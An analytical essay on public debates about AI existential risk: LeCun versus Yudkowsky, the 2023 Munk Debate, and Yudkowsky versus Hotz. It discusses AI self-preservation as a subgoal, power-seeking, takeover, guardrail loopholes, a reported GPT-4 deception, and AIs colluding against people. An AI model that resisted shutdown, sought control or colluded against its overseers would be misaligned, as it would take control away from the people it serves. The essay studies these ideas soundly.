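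LeCun also wrote that the worst that could happen was that people would fail to find a good way to make such machines safe and "we won't deploy them". For this to be true, the developers would have to notice the danger and all of them would have to hold back. If five companies could each build the machine, and each independently had a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all five would do so is about 59%. The machine would also have to be harmless while its developers were testing it.

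### Who has to prove what?

Yudkowsky and LeCun also disagreed, mostly without saying so, about who had the burden of proof. LeCun wrote that scientists must learn to avoid deluding themselves, and that they learn this by doing a PhD, getting research past an advisor and surviving peer review. The remark is a reason to check the self-taught Yudkowsky's arguments carefully, but LeCun didn't identify a mistake in any of them in it. Peer review also had not settled whether LeCun's own design would be safe.

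LeCun also called a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it very quickly, "utterly impossible". One of his defenders in the comments thought this too strong even for the fastest version, and put the chance of a takeoff lasting months at more than 10%. A catastrophe could also happen without a sudden takeoff. Another commenter described a slow failure in which ordinary business incentives lead to disaster without anyone intending it.

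The same confusion appeared on Facebook that week, when LeCun told the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that neither Bengio nor Hinton thought AI would kill everyone "with any significant probability". Aaronson replied that Bengio had signed the pause letter, and that Hinton had called it "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. LeCun answered that the worry was about catastrophic disruption of political, economic and environmental systems, and he doubted that it included an uncontrollable hard takeoff. None of them gave a number, and the strength of Hinton's claim depends on whether "not inconceivable" means one chance in a million or one in three.

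Each side can make the other's view look improbable by counting the steps it requires. LeCun thought disaster would require many engineering mistakes in a row. Someone with Yudkowsky's view could reply that safety requires developers to choose the right goals, get them into the machine and keep them there as it becomes more capable. Five independent steps that are each 80% likely have a combined probability of about 33%, whether they lead to disaster or to safety. Which outcome is more likely therefore depends heavily on what happens if people do nothing special, and LeCun and Yudkowsky disagreed about that.

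This argument about the burden of proof continued long afterwards. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that people who worry about AI have no standard argument for a critic to answer. They treated Yudkowsky as the community's central figure and discussed the book he had written with his colleague Nate Soares. The complaint has some merit, because Yudkowsky has said that his conversations change drastically depending on what each listener finds hard to accept. That is a sensible way to talk to one person, but critics can't easily tell when they have answered the case.

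### The harm of frightening people

Part of the exchange was about whether Yudkowsky's warnings were harmful. LeCun accused him of scaremongering, and a critic quoted the advice he gave high-school students on Lex Fridman's podcast, "don't expect to live long". Yudkowsky pointed out that LeCun was a leading employee of Facebook, which he said had contributed to many cases of teenage depression. He added that this could not justify his own conduct.

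People were frightened. In *Full Transcript*, a record of Yudkowsky's interview on the Bankless podcast, one of the hosts says he doesn't know how he will feel the next day and asks, laughing, for counselling. The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn* says members of a Discord group for the campaign PauseAI reported "months of grief" and trouble sleeping and eating. LeCun and the AI researcher François Chollet responded to the members' statements, and Chollet compared AI doomers to an apocalyptic cult.

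The harm done by frightening teenagers is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous. LeCun spoke of "scaremongering about an asteroid", but whether astronomers should warn people about an asteroid depends on whether it is coming. If it is, they should say so, though they could choose their words carefully when speaking to teenagers; otherwise, the warning would do harm for nothing. LeCun's complaint therefore assumes that he is right about the risk. It is still a good reason not to overstate one's confidence, and that applies to Yudkowsky even if the danger is real.

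### Mowshowitz's verdict and the case for LeCun

Mowshowitz called LeCun's position on corporate law "Obvious Nonsense" and accused him of acting in bad faith. He allowed that a reader might find Yudkowsky arrogant or overconfident. He also criticised the psychologist Geoffrey Miller for suggesting that people could eventually escape anything short of extinction. Mowshowitz believed that people who lose control to something smarter that doesn't want them to flourish never get it back.

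Mowshowitz sometimes read LeCun unfairly. He wrote that LeCun seemed "literally" to be saying that superintelligent beings would pose zero risk because of corporate law. A commenter objected that this was neither stated nor implied in the post Mowshowitz had linked to, and Mowshowitz agreed to edit a line. As another reply pointed out, LeCun did come close to claiming zero risk when he said the worst outcome was non-deployment. Mowshowitz also wrote that LeCun seemed to treat peer review as the way to avoid false beliefs, but LeCun had called it part of an essential step in becoming a scientist.

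The charge of bad faith is weaker still. Several commenters suspected that LeCun's salary, or concern that Meta's personnel department would read his posts, had shaped what he said. But he had made much the same argument in 2016 and 2019, which suggests that he believed it. He has since left Meta, and *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) lists him as executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. He still objects to alarm about AI, though Fortune (2026) reports him arguing about jobs rather than extinction. His continued objections after leaving Meta are only modest evidence of sincerity, because he still has a commercial interest in AI.

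The best defence of LeCun came from the comments. One reader said that he treats AI safety as engineering, like aviation or car safety. Engineers can understand and debug each part of a self-driving car separately, but the parts interact with one another and with varied surroundings, so the car needs a great deal of testing and redundancy. On this view, disagreeing with LeCun about safety implies disagreeing about what kind of AI people will build. Another reader took him to mean that the danger is very low today, the problem looks manageable in several ways, and people can reconsider if things start to go badly. This is a much stronger position than the one Mowshowitz attacked. It depends on enough warning and on companies such as Meta being willing to stop, and the same reader thought technical experts should spend more time debating the question of warning.

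Twitter made it easy to ask for that kind of clarification. One commenter reported asking LeCun directly about his views and hearing that they were the same as Hinton's and Aaronson's. Readers could also check Mowshowitz's paraphrases against LeCun's posts. But short posts left little room for definitions and conditions. LeCun could call a hard takeoff impossible without saying whether he meant days or months, and "we won't deploy them" left out everything that would have to go right first. Yudkowsky had more room to set out his own conditions in his later, much longer debates with George Hotz and Stephen Wolfram.

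## The Munk Debate of June 2023

Two months after the Twitter exchange, LeCun defended much the same position in Toronto at the Munk Debates, a Canadian series in which invited speakers argue over a motion. According to Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), the motion for 22 June 2023 was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". The debate sold out Roy Thomson Hall, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. Bengio argued for the motion with Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT who had helped to lead the call for a pause. LeCun argued against it with Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who had already opposed Russell on the Munk podcast in 2021.

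Tegmark spoke first, followed by LeCun, Bengio and Mitchell, with six minutes each. Next came three-minute rebuttals, about 40 minutes of open discussion, and then closing statements. Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-generated summary of the recording, describes the order of events but often doesn't identify the speaker. The clearest record of the four positions is the interviews by the moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, just before the debate.

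On stage, Griffiths used Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which covers the permanent destruction of humanity's potential as well as extinction. This broader definition matters for the motion because Tegmark and Bengio spent more time on how people might lose control than on how they might die.

### Tegmark's three routes to disaster

Tegmark told Griffiths that AI could wipe people out in three ways. The one people talk about most is rogue AI, a system that relentlessly pursues a goal out of line with human goals. He compared this to people cutting down the rainforest for money and driving species extinct as a by-product. The second is malicious use. Even an AI that always obeys its owner would be deadly if the owner were the kind of person who commits mass shootings, because then "it's the human being unaligned". The third, which he called the most obvious and the least discussed,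 is that AI outcompetes people. Companies that keep human workers and a human chief executive lose to companies that replace them with AI, armies with human generals lose to armies with AI generals, and eventually countries with human governments lose too.

Of Tegmark's three arguments, only the one about rogue AI involves a machine that seeks power. In the malicious-use argument, the AI does what its owner tells it to do, and in the competition argument, people voluntarily give up power through a series of individually sensible decisions. Even if LeCun and Mitchell had proved that no machine would ever seek power, they would not have refuted these other two arguments.

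Tegmark's competition argument doesn't explain how people would go from being economically useless to being extinct. He said that once people are neither needed nor in control, "it's pretty obvious that that could end badly". But retired people produce little and often live well, because others respect their savings and legal rights. Tegmark needs a reason why whoever is in charge would stop respecting human claims, and the natural one is that a rogue AI or a malicious owner is in charge. He doesn't need to show that extinction would follow if the permanent loss of control is already an existential catastrophe, as it is on Bostrom's definition when it destroys humanity's potential.

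In Video Highlight's summary, the opponents doubt that companies using AI will reliably do better than their rivals, and point out that people did not lose their agency when they got writing or calculators. The comparison is weak against Tegmark's case because calculators never made decisions for people. Tegmark himself had supplied a better objection when he told Griffiths that biologists had agreed to ban biological weapons and had given up cloning people, although there was money to be made from it. If rules can restrain that competition, they might also stop AI from replacing generals and chief executives.

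### LeCun's guardrails

LeCun mainly argued that making AI safe is "just another engineering problem". He compared a demand for safe human-level AI today to a demand for safe turbojets in 1930, before anyone had a working design. He told Griffiths that human-level AI will not suddenly emerge and that people will have to build it deliberately. They would start with systems much less intelligent than humans, which they could run in a closed environment and turn off. On stage, he described starting with something about as smart as a mouse, checking that it behaves, and only then making it smarter.

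Tegmark had tried to answer this in his opening statement, before LeCun spoke. He argued that technology has grown more destructive, from rocks to bombs to nuclear weapons. Learning from mistakes works while each mistake is survivable, he said, but superhuman AI would be too powerful for that. LeCun's method needs failures to appear while the system is still weak. Engineers would learn something from a mouse-level system that misbehaves, but one that behaves well may do so only because it is too weak to do otherwise, and they can't tell whether this is the case by testing at that level.

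LeCun also proposed a design called objective-driven AI. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes a system with a world model, which predicts the outcomes of possible actions, and a cost module, which assigns a cost to each predicted outcome. The designers fix one part of the cost module, which the system cannot alter, while another part learns from experience to estimate future costs. The system searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost. Every plan must also satisfy safety conditions called guardrails, and on stage LeCun added that designers could hardwire something like empathy in the same way.

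A language model such as ChatGPT instead produces its answer one word or part of a word at a time, predicting each from the text so far, without having to check a complete plan against a fixed rule first. Its makers train it to refuse dangerous requests, but the refusal is learned behaviour, and users keep finding prompts that get round it. LeCun called such systems "intrinsically unsafe".

An invented example shows both the attraction of his design and a problem with it. A robot has to carry hot coffee across an office as fast as possible, and its guardrail rules out any plan with more than a 0.1% chance of scalding someone. It considers three plans:

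| Plan | Predicted time | Predicted chance of scalding someone | Allowed by the guardrail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight through the crowd | 20 seconds | 5% | No |
| Walk round the edge of the room | 35 seconds | 0.05% | Yes |
| Lock everyone else out, then walk straight across | 25 seconds | 0% | Yes |

The guardrail stops the robot from walking through the crowd, as intended. But the robot then locks everybody out, because that is the fastest remaining plan and no guardrail covers doors. The designers can add one once they notice the problem, but the system's search will also cover plans they never thought of, and these will often include taking control of its surroundings. Bengio's argument about subgoals therefore applies more directly to LeCun's design than to the chatbots LeCun wanted to replace.

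In *Munk AI debate*, Byrnes expects the design to produce human-level AIs that pursue their own interests "with callous disregard for humanity". He says that if LeCun accepted this, many of his other arguments would fail too. One is that good people will always have more powerful AI than bad people, because they are more numerous and have more money. Those advantages don't help if nobody knows how to build a powerful AI that stays on the good people's side.

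LeCun said in the interview that his design was a potential solution "which we haven't built" and that "we don't know if it works". A few sentences later he said, "I have a solution. So I'm not worried." The audience in the hall may have heard his confidence without these caveats. A self-described sceptic of AI doom, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, thought LeCun had argued well but might have misled people by not telling them his plan was speculative.

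LeCun also argued that even if the design failed, people would not build dangerous machines because nobody would want them. He gave the example of the nuclear-powered cars and rockets of the 1950s, which engineers abandoned as too dangerous. That restraint was real, but the same countries went on building nuclear weapons. Bengio replied on stage that fossil fuel companies had hidden the harm they were doing because it was profitable. Buyers will avoid a product that is likely to kill them, but they have much less reason to avoid one whose danger falls mostly on other people or comes years later.

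### Bengio's subgoal

Bengio gave the debate's clearest statement of instrumental convergence, although he did not use the term. When Griffiths asked him why an AI would want to harm people, Bengio replied that for almost any goal "a very useful subgoal is self-preservation", since an agent has to survive to achieve its goal. He said it may also need to control its environment, which could mean controlling, pleasing or fooling people. He added that it is very hard to tell a machine exactly what we intend, and that the gap between what we write and what we mean could lead it to protect itself and do things that are bad for us.

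Here Bengio moved quickly from the usefulness claim to the prediction claim. He first called self-preservation "very useful", and two sentences later he described the machine as having it "as a goal". But an agent may never pursue something that would be useful to it, as Gallow's billion-dollar example showed. Bengio did give the difficulty of specifying the machine's goals as a reason to expect them to go wrong. He gave less reason to think that a machine with slightly wrong goals would find it worthwhile to control people, and he spoke of what might happen rather than what would.

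When Griffiths asked Bengio what he most wanted the audience to remember, Bengio talked about access to AI. He said that once AI smarter than people is easy to get, somebody with bad intentions or a poor understanding of it will almost certainly give it instructions that lead to catastrophe. On stage he added that machines might develop self-preservation goals of their own, and that losing control of our destiny would count as an existential catastrophe even if people survived. Most of his case did not depend on the claim that power is useful for almost any goal.

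### Mitchell and the "dumb superintelligence"

Mitchell denied that AI posed any existential threat in the foreseeable future. She told Griffiths that present AI systems "have no desires" and are tools that people use. She said people attribute goals to the systems because they talk like us. Her example was a widely reported story in which GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out bots, and lied to him about being a robot. Mitchell had looked into it and found that GPT-4 could not hire anyone or even use the web, and that a person had suggested using a hired worker and had typed everything in.

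Her correction removes a piece of evidence for the prediction claim, and it was useful to an audience that had probably heard the story, but it is not evidence that more capable systems will behave well. It also fits GPT-4 in 2023 much better than the AI agents of 2026, which work for long stretches with far less human prompting. Even in 2023, one of the proponents pointed out that a developer could wrap a chatbot in a program that gives it goals, and that it might then adopt deception as a subgoal. Mitchell's side answered that claims of AI deception often reflect what people had prompted the system to do. This was one of the few times the two sides argued about the same evidence.

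Mitchell's reassurance that AI systems have no goals of their own also fit poorly with her partner LeCun's plan to replace them with systems built around objectives. LeCun thought human-level AI might come within a couple of decades, while Mitchell thought it was much further off. The audience could vote against the motion for either speaker's reasons, but if LeCun was right about the timing, Mitchell's main reason failed.

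Mitchell then attacked what she called the fallacy of dumb superintelligence, in which people ask a superintelligent machine to fix climate change and it does so by killing them all. She argued that a machine smarter than us in every way would have the common sense to know what the request meant and why people had made it. She had made the same argument in 2021, when, according to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, she said that a machine unable to work out what we really mean by incomplete instructions would not deserve to be called truly intelligent.

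Mitchell thought the only plausible scenario was one in which people used AI to destroy humanity. She still doubted that AI would give them a uniquely powerful new weapon, because any attack would have to get through the layers of protection that society's institutions and technologies provide. She wanted people to take the risks of disinformation, bias and lost jobs seriously instead.

### Who took a position on each claim

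| | Tegmark | Bengio | LeCun | Mitchell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive claim | Ignored | Ignored | Denied | Denied only that present systems want anything |
| Usefulness claim | Implied by the rainforest example | Asserted | Ignored | Ignored |
| Optimality claim | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
| Prediction claim | Asserted as a real possibility | Asserted as a real possibility | Denied | Denied for the foreseeable future |
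| Takeover claim | Asserted | Asserted, with some uncertainty | Denied | Denied |
| Possibility claim | Asserted | Asserted | Denied | Denied |

All four debaters took a position on the prediction, takeover and possibility claims, and their most productive exchanges were about these. They hardly engaged with each other on the underlying theory. Nobody mentioned the theorems about perfect maximisers, but that matters little in a debate for a general audience. It matters more that each side discussed only one of the drive and usefulness claims.

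### Dominance against survival

When Griffiths asked LeCun about Hinton's change of mind, LeCun rejected the idea that "if the system is intelligent necessarily it will dominate". He said this was not even true of people, since those who want to lead are generally not the smartest. In the interview and on stage, he also repeated the comparison with other animals from his 2019 article with Zador.

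Bengio's argument does not require AI to have a drive to dominate. An orangutan with no wish to lead others still runs away from a leopard. LeCun knew the difference between such a drive and an instrumental subgoal, because he had conceded in 2019 that instrumental subgoals exist. By continuing to argue against the drive, he gave the audience a good reason to reject a claim that neither of his opponents was defending.

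He did have a relevant answer, and he gave part of it at the same time when he said people would build machines to be "subservient to us". The full answer is that survival may well be useful to a machine, but engineers can make obedience matter more to it than anything it could gain by surviving. Bengio would have had to explain why that is too hard, rather than call it a misunderstanding. He did so in the interview, when he mentioned evidence from economics and more than a decade of AI research that people struggle to specify what they want. So the two of them disagreed about whether engineers can specify obedience and build it into a machine. A 40-minute discussion would have been long enough to explore that, but the argument about dominance got in the way.

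### Understanding and not caring

Several readers thought that the proponents had missed an easy reply to Mitchell. One commenter on Karl von Wendt's LessWrong post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* wrote that the machine would understand what we intended and "just not care". Von Wendt gave the example of farm animals. We understand fairly well what chickens, pigs and cows want, and still treat them very badly. Byrnes makes the point by distinguishing knowing that mice are smaller than elephants from knowing that it is bad to murder your friend and take his belongings, both of which people call common sense. A clever sociopath has the first and can recite the second, but the second does not motivate him.

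This is a good reply to Mitchell's conclusion, but it doesn't show that she attacked a strawman. Bengio had told Griffiths that a machine might take actions that "maybe the AI doesn't realize is really bad for us", and Mitchell said a superintelligence could not fail to realise this. She was right about that version of the argument, and Bengio would have done better to leave it out, but she was wrong to treat it as the only version.

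One of the proponents came close to the stronger reply during the discussion. According to Video Highlight, someone argued that intelligence is a tool and not good in itself, that a more intelligent Hitler would have been worse, and that it was naive to expect a smarter AI to care about people. The remark was a response to the idea that intelligence is generally beneficial, which von Wendt attributes to LeCun. Nobody seems to have connected the remark with Mitchell's climate example.

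Mitchell's point may still have some value. If a machine understands what people mean, its makers can use that understanding to train it to do what they meant, without listing every exception. That would ease the problem doors pose for LeCun's guardrails, though the training might not work. Another LessWrong commenter stated the position fairly, saying that a machine that can understand an instruction correctly may or may not follow it correctly.

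### "Not zero percent" and "negligible"

*Munk Debate on AI* (2025) quotes Tegmark as saying at one point, "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent." LeCun called the risk "negligible". According to von Wendt, LeCun compared it to the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. Both statements could be true, because a risk that small is not zero but most people would neglect it.

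Tegmark's claim that the risk was "not zero percent" was much weaker than what he had told Griffiths, which was that the matter was "very imminent" and that the world could not let companies do whatever they wanted for ten more years. Von Wendt took him to put the risk above 10%. In his closing statement, Tegmark kept to the weaker claim and told the audience that they did not have to be certain to vote for the motion. If this was a retreat, it was not a full motte-and-bailey, because he did not go back to the bolder claim once he was safe from challenge.

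Tegmark was right that the motion did not require certainty. A doctor can say that a tumour threatens a patient's life without being sure that it will kill her. But "not zero" is too weak a reading of the motion. Almost every technology would then pose an existential threat, since hardly anything has a probability of exactly zero, and there would have been nothing to debate. The natural reading, between these two, is that the risk is too large to neglect. This is the possibility claim, which LeCun denied by calling the risk "negligible", so Tegmark could have had a real disagreement with him by defending it.

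Tegmark pressed his opponents for probabilities. Mitchell declined to give one, though she said that it was quite low and not zero. The doom sceptic on the Effective Altruism Forum found Tegmark's repeated questions annoying, and "barely an argument". Though not an argument, the questions were sensible because without an answer nobody in the hall could tell whether "negligible" meant one in a thousand or one in a billion. The size of the probability matters because, with eight billion people alive, a one-in-100-million chance of extinction amounts to 80 expected deaths, and a 10% chance to 800 million.

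*Munk Debate on AI* proposes a different motion, such as that AI researchers should slow down for the sake of humanity, or should release their most advanced models openly. On stage, LeCun argued for open AI systems, which he compared to Wikipedia, and Bengio worried about what somebody would do with them. Open release also creates a problem for LeCun's design, because guardrails protect nobody if anyone who downloads the system can remove them. A motion on openness would have made the debaters discuss this problem. But it would not have clarified the size of the risk, since people can oppose a slowdown while thinking the danger is large.

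### Where the four engaged with one another

Some of the exchanges were better than this, and the best was Bengio's response to LeCun's proposal for objective-driven AI. Bengio said that if LeCun was proposing solutions to the safety problem, he must believe that "there is a problem that needs to be fixed". LeCun could hardly deny it, since he had called the work "difficult, arduous".

Whether this concedes the motion depends on whether one counts the risk before or after engineers work to reduce it. Byrnes uses fires as an analogy. An outsider can correctly say that fires spreading through a city are not much of a problem nowadays, but that is true only because the fire chief thinks about them constantly. LeCun spoke like the outsider, describing the risk that would remain once engineers had done their job, while Tegmark and Bengio spoke like the chief. The motion was about what AI research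 and development "poses", and it is unclear whether that word refers to the risk before or after this work.

Bengio also responded to Mitchell's demand for evidence. He granted that nobody has evidence of a teapot flying between the planets, an allusion to Bertrand Russell's example of a claim one need not disprove, but he said there was plenty of evidence that AI systems were becoming more capable. This was a fair answer to the charge of pure speculation. Growing capability is evidence that AI could become dangerous, but it is little help in predicting what AI would try to do.

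The two sides also addressed the same question on misuse. Tegmark asked LeCun how he would stop someone from giving an obedient AI the goal of taking over the world. LeCun replied that defenders would have better AI, and that social networks already relied on AI to take down hate speech and propaganda. He admitted that the attacker sometimes has the advantage. One could object that a network can do well while missing a tenth of its hateful posts, whereas missing a single engineered pandemic might be a disaster.

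### What observers thought went wrong

Byrnes, who supported the motion, found five ways in which the two sides had talked past each other:

1. LeCun saw no existential risk because people would solve the problem, while Tegmark and Bengio wanted people to acknowledge the risk so that they would solve it.
2. The speakers drifted into how soon dangerous AI might arrive and whether language models would lead to it, though the motion had no date and named no technology.
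3. Both sides made their arguments in ways that also conveyed a general feeling for or against AI.
4. Everyone slid from whether the risk exists to what governments should do about it.
5. Mitchell argued that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, which does not bear on whether the risk exists.

Byrnes's list of five problems leaves out power-seeking, even though he works on AI safety and the mismatch between LeCun and Bengio on it was clear. This may be because he traced his disagreement with LeCun to AI design and his disagreement with Mitchell mainly to timing, and neither depends on what "wanting power" means. The confusion about dominance was probably one of the smaller obstacles. All five problems could have arisen even if LeCun had granted the usefulness claim at the start.

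Byrnes, who was on Bengio's side, thought Bengio had come close to conceding that one should worry only if dangerous AI is less than 20 years away. If he did, he put his view badly, because he had told Griffiths that he would be worried even if it were 20 years off, and that the work had to start now whether it was three years away or 30. Byrnes replied to Mitchell that nobody should be 99% confident about what AI research will not achieve in 30 years, and that people routinely plan that far ahead for climate policy and pensions. Mitchell had told Griffiths that she could not possibly say what AI would be like in 500 years. The motion had no date, so her answer leaves open whether it is true.

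Byrnes also disputed Mitchell's standard of evidence. She had compared restricting AI to halting vaccination over unfounded fears. He asked readers to imagine that astronomers see a fleet of alien spaceships approaching. Nobody could produce a tested model of the chance that the aliens would wipe us out, but he argued that calling that chance negligible would be absurd. The example counters a demand for tested models, but Mitchell could answer that everyone can see the fleet, whereas the superintelligence is itself a prediction.

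Von Wendt blamed the proponents' presentation. He thought Tegmark or Bengio should have begun with instrumental goals and the thesis that intelligence can serve any goal, and returned to these ideas whenever an opponent said that an AI would have no reason to do harm. That would have shown that LeCun was changing the subject. Von Wendt's preferred version of this argument, which he calls the "game of dominance", would have been a poor choice against an opponent whose favourite argument was that machines have no desire to dominate.

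Commenters doubted that the framework would have achieved so much. One accepted that a very intelligent AI could have almost any goal, but said this was "very, very little evidence" about what AI systems will be like. Another pointed out that developers do not pick a mind at random from all possible minds, so the number of unfriendly ones proves little. Thorstad's objection to counting preferences is similar. The framework would have provided an answer to "why would it?", but a well-prepared opponent would then have asked how likely that was.

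Von Wendt wrote that one side of the debate relied on science and rationality and the other on rules of thumb, such as the idea that people have always been afraid of technology. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that Tegmark's history of ever deadlier weapons was also a rule of thumb, and that the speakers used both as weak evidence to introduce better arguments. The reply seems right. Von Wendt also corrected his table of positions after Bengio wrote in. He had listed Bengio's figure of 10% to 50% as the risk of catastrophe, but it was the chance of superhuman AI, which Bengio had taken from a show of hands in a room of researchers.

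Viewers disagreed about which side had the better arguments. One LessWrong reader thought LeCun and Mitchell made the best points of the evening, including that AI may help with other existential risks, and accused Tegmark of using strawmen and appeals to authority. He still moved slightly towards Bengio, because LeCun and Mitchell had told him only things he already believed. The doom sceptic rated Bengio the best of the four and thought Mitchell had not prepared for the obvious replies. The organisers recorded a swing of three percentage points to LeCun and Mitchell among the audience in the hall, after the electronic voting had broken down.

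### LeCun's bet on language models

The LessWrong reader particularly admired LeCun for making a prediction that others could check. LeCun had told Griffiths, "My bet is that within five years, those autoregressive LLMs will disappear", referring to models that predict each piece of text from what came before. He expected more controllable systems to replace them, perhaps ones able to reason and plan.

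The bet runs until June 2028. As of October 2026 he is losing so far, because the leading chatbots and AI agents still run on autoregressive language models, which he expected developers to drop. Developers have added some of what he found missing by training these models to reason at length before they answer and to carry out plans with software tools. Tegmark's forecasting was no better. He told Griffiths that many people expected superhuman intelligence in two years or even the following year, but it had not arrived by the summer of 2025.

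LeCun's bet matters to his argument as well as to his reputation as a forecaster. In the interview he said that if scaling up language models led to human-level intelligence, the result would be "intrinsically unsafe". He was not worried, because he thought scaling would not lead there and that something safer would replace language models first. If language models are still dominant in 2028, he will lose the second reason, and his case against the motion will depend much more on scaling not leading to human-level intelligence.

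## Yudkowsky and George Hotz, August 2023

On 15 August 2023, less than two months after the Munk Debate, Yudkowsky debated George Hotz online for about 90 minutes. Hotz, who accepted more of Yudkowsky's premises than LeCun had, is a programmer who became famous for breaking the software locks on the iPhone and the PlayStation 3. By 2023 he was running an AI start-up. Glasp's *What Are the Risks of AI Superintelligence According to Hotz and Yudkowsky?* (2023) reproduces the opening words of the moderator, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who gave the subject as "AI safety and related topics" and promised mostly to stay out of the way. Hotz chose most of the questions.

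### What Hotz granted

Hotz began by accepting that an AI could improve its own design and that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal (Bostrom's orthogonality thesis). He did not expect superintelligence within ten years, but he allowed that AI might surpass people at every task by then, including manipulation and the design of further AI. He also accepted that a large enough gap in intelligence would be dangerous. According to a commenter's transcription on *Summary of and Thoughts on the Hotz/Yudkowsky Debate*, he said that if aliens were billions of times smarter than humanity, "we're in trouble". He denied that an AI could become so capable so quickly on a server farm that it would kill everyone with microscopic diamond robots. He called this an extraordinary claim that required extraordinary evidence.

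These concessions do not settle the prediction claim, because a machine that could have almost any goal might have a harmless one. According to Miessler (2023), in *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate*, Hotz also doubted that AI systems would develop goals contrary to ours. Yudkowsky answered that a system that becomes able to solve problems tends to become able to want things too. Miessler found this answer "rock solid", but he restated it as a claim about evolution, that goals are an advantage creatures acquire as they advance. LeCun's earlier objection that AI systems never went through natural selection applies to that version.

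Hotz conceded much more in a debate the same month with Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture. He started from LeCun's position, saying that people's desire for power comes from evolution and that powerful optimisers would not seek power by default. Leahy replied that nobody tells a chess program to collect queens, but it will normally give up a pawn to get one because a queen gives it more options. Hotz accepted this and said he shouldn't have challenged the point. He said, "I think power seeking is inevitable in an optimizer." He did not expect GPT models to seek power, but he thought people would build the kind of algorithm that would.

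Hotz had therefore accepted the usefulness claim and something close to the prediction claim within a few minutes. Leahy's example probably worked because a chess program obviously feels no desire for queens, so he and Hotz did not get stuck on dominance as LeCun and Bengio had. Hotz then asked whether a machine that sought power would get it. He said he sought power himself, but people kept telling him no.

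### How fast AI will improve

In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hotz kept returning to how quickly AI would improve. He argued that a slow rise would leave time to solve alignment, and that politicians would reasonably want to know whether superintelligence was one year away or a thousand. Yudkowsky thought the outcome of AI development was much easier to predict than its timing. His argument required only that machines eventually become sufficiently more capable than people, however long that took. Hotz repeatedly took this as agreement that there would be no "foom", a sudden leap in ability. Yudkowsky replied that he had not agreed to that, and that his argument did not depend on it.

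The next day, Hotz (2023) gave the arithmetic behind his confidence in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He estimated that all the world's machines could perform 2 zettaflops, or 2 billion trillion calculations a second, and all human brains 160,000 zettaflops. At his rate of one doubling every four years, the machines would need about 16 doublings, or about 65 years, to catch up.

His own figures imply a somewhat faster rise. He put world production at 0.5 zettaflops a year, 25% of the existing stock, and assumed that production would grow in proportion to the stock. Growth of 25% a year doubles the total every 3.1 years, so the machines would catch up in about 50 years. If he also overestimated the brain's computing power tenfold, as one commenter thought he might have, it would take about 40.

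Even 40 years is hardly a sudden leap. But Hotz also assumed that machines and people are about equally good at working together, which he called "a wash", and Yudkowsky disputed this. He had argued in April that people combine their abilities badly, and he now added that no group of humans could beat the chess program Stockfish 15, even with unlimited practice. If he is right, machines could outmatch humanity long before their total computing power equals that of all human brains.

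Speed matters more to Hotz's other hope, that many AIs would keep one another in check. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If AI capability doubles every two years, the leader's system is about 19% more capable. If it doubles every month, the leader's system is 64 times more capable, and the rival can hardly restrain it. Timing was therefore a crux for Hotz but not for Yudkowsky, who expected people to fall behind whether or not the AIs stayed level with one another. *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* criticizes Yudkowsky for treating a fast takeoff as though there were no real disagreement about it, and Hotz for inferring from not knowing the timeline that it was many decades long.

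### Physical limits

Hotz also argued that physics leaves little room for machines to outdo the brain. The Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Hotz thought that evolution had brought the brain close to this limit, while current silicon uses 10 to 10,000 times the minimum. Yudkowsky estimated that the brain uses about a million times the minimum.

Hotz's own estimate of the brain's speed supports Yudkowsky's side. A brain that runs on 20 watts and performs 10^16 operations a second uses 2 × 10^-15 joules per operation, roughly 700,000 times the Landauer minimum for erasing one bit at body temperature. The gap is smaller if each operation erases many bits. A commenter who allowed for a slower brain still put the gap at about 10,000 times.

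Even if Hotz were right about the brain, the limit would apply to energy per operation, not to the total amount of thinking. A data centre drawing 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains. If its chips were 10,000 times less efficient than a brain, it could still do the work of 500 brains. If they were ten times less efficient, it could do the work of 500,000.

Hotz's argument about search was better. He said that no superintelligence will guess the keys of AES, a standard encryption method, so it may also fail to design diamond robots at the first attempt. This is a fair warning against treating intelligence as magic, but cryptographers designed AES to have no shortcuts, so its difficulty does not show that chemistry has none. When Hotz called self-replicating machines a pipe dream, Yudkowsky cited bacteria as an existing example. Yudkowsky said that his argument did not depend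 on the robots and that mentioning them might lose him listeners, though he expected a real superintelligence to use them.

### Could AIs trust one another?

Yudkowsky compared people to planets and helpful AIs to moons. Other AIs would be suns, working together against humanity, and no number of planets and moons could outweigh a sun. Hotz asked why the suns would work together, since people mostly fight wars against other people. They ended up arguing about the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation. Suppose two AIs agree to share some resources, and each must then choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, whether to keep the agreement or break it. In this table A's gain comes first:

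| | B keeps the agreement | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the agreement | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A breaks it | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the agreement, A gets 3 by breaking it and 2 by keeping it. If B breaks it, A gets 1 by breaking it too and 0 by keeping it. So A does better by breaking the agreement whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 1, though each would have had 2 if both had kept it. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* defines the dilemma by this combination of incentives and outcome.

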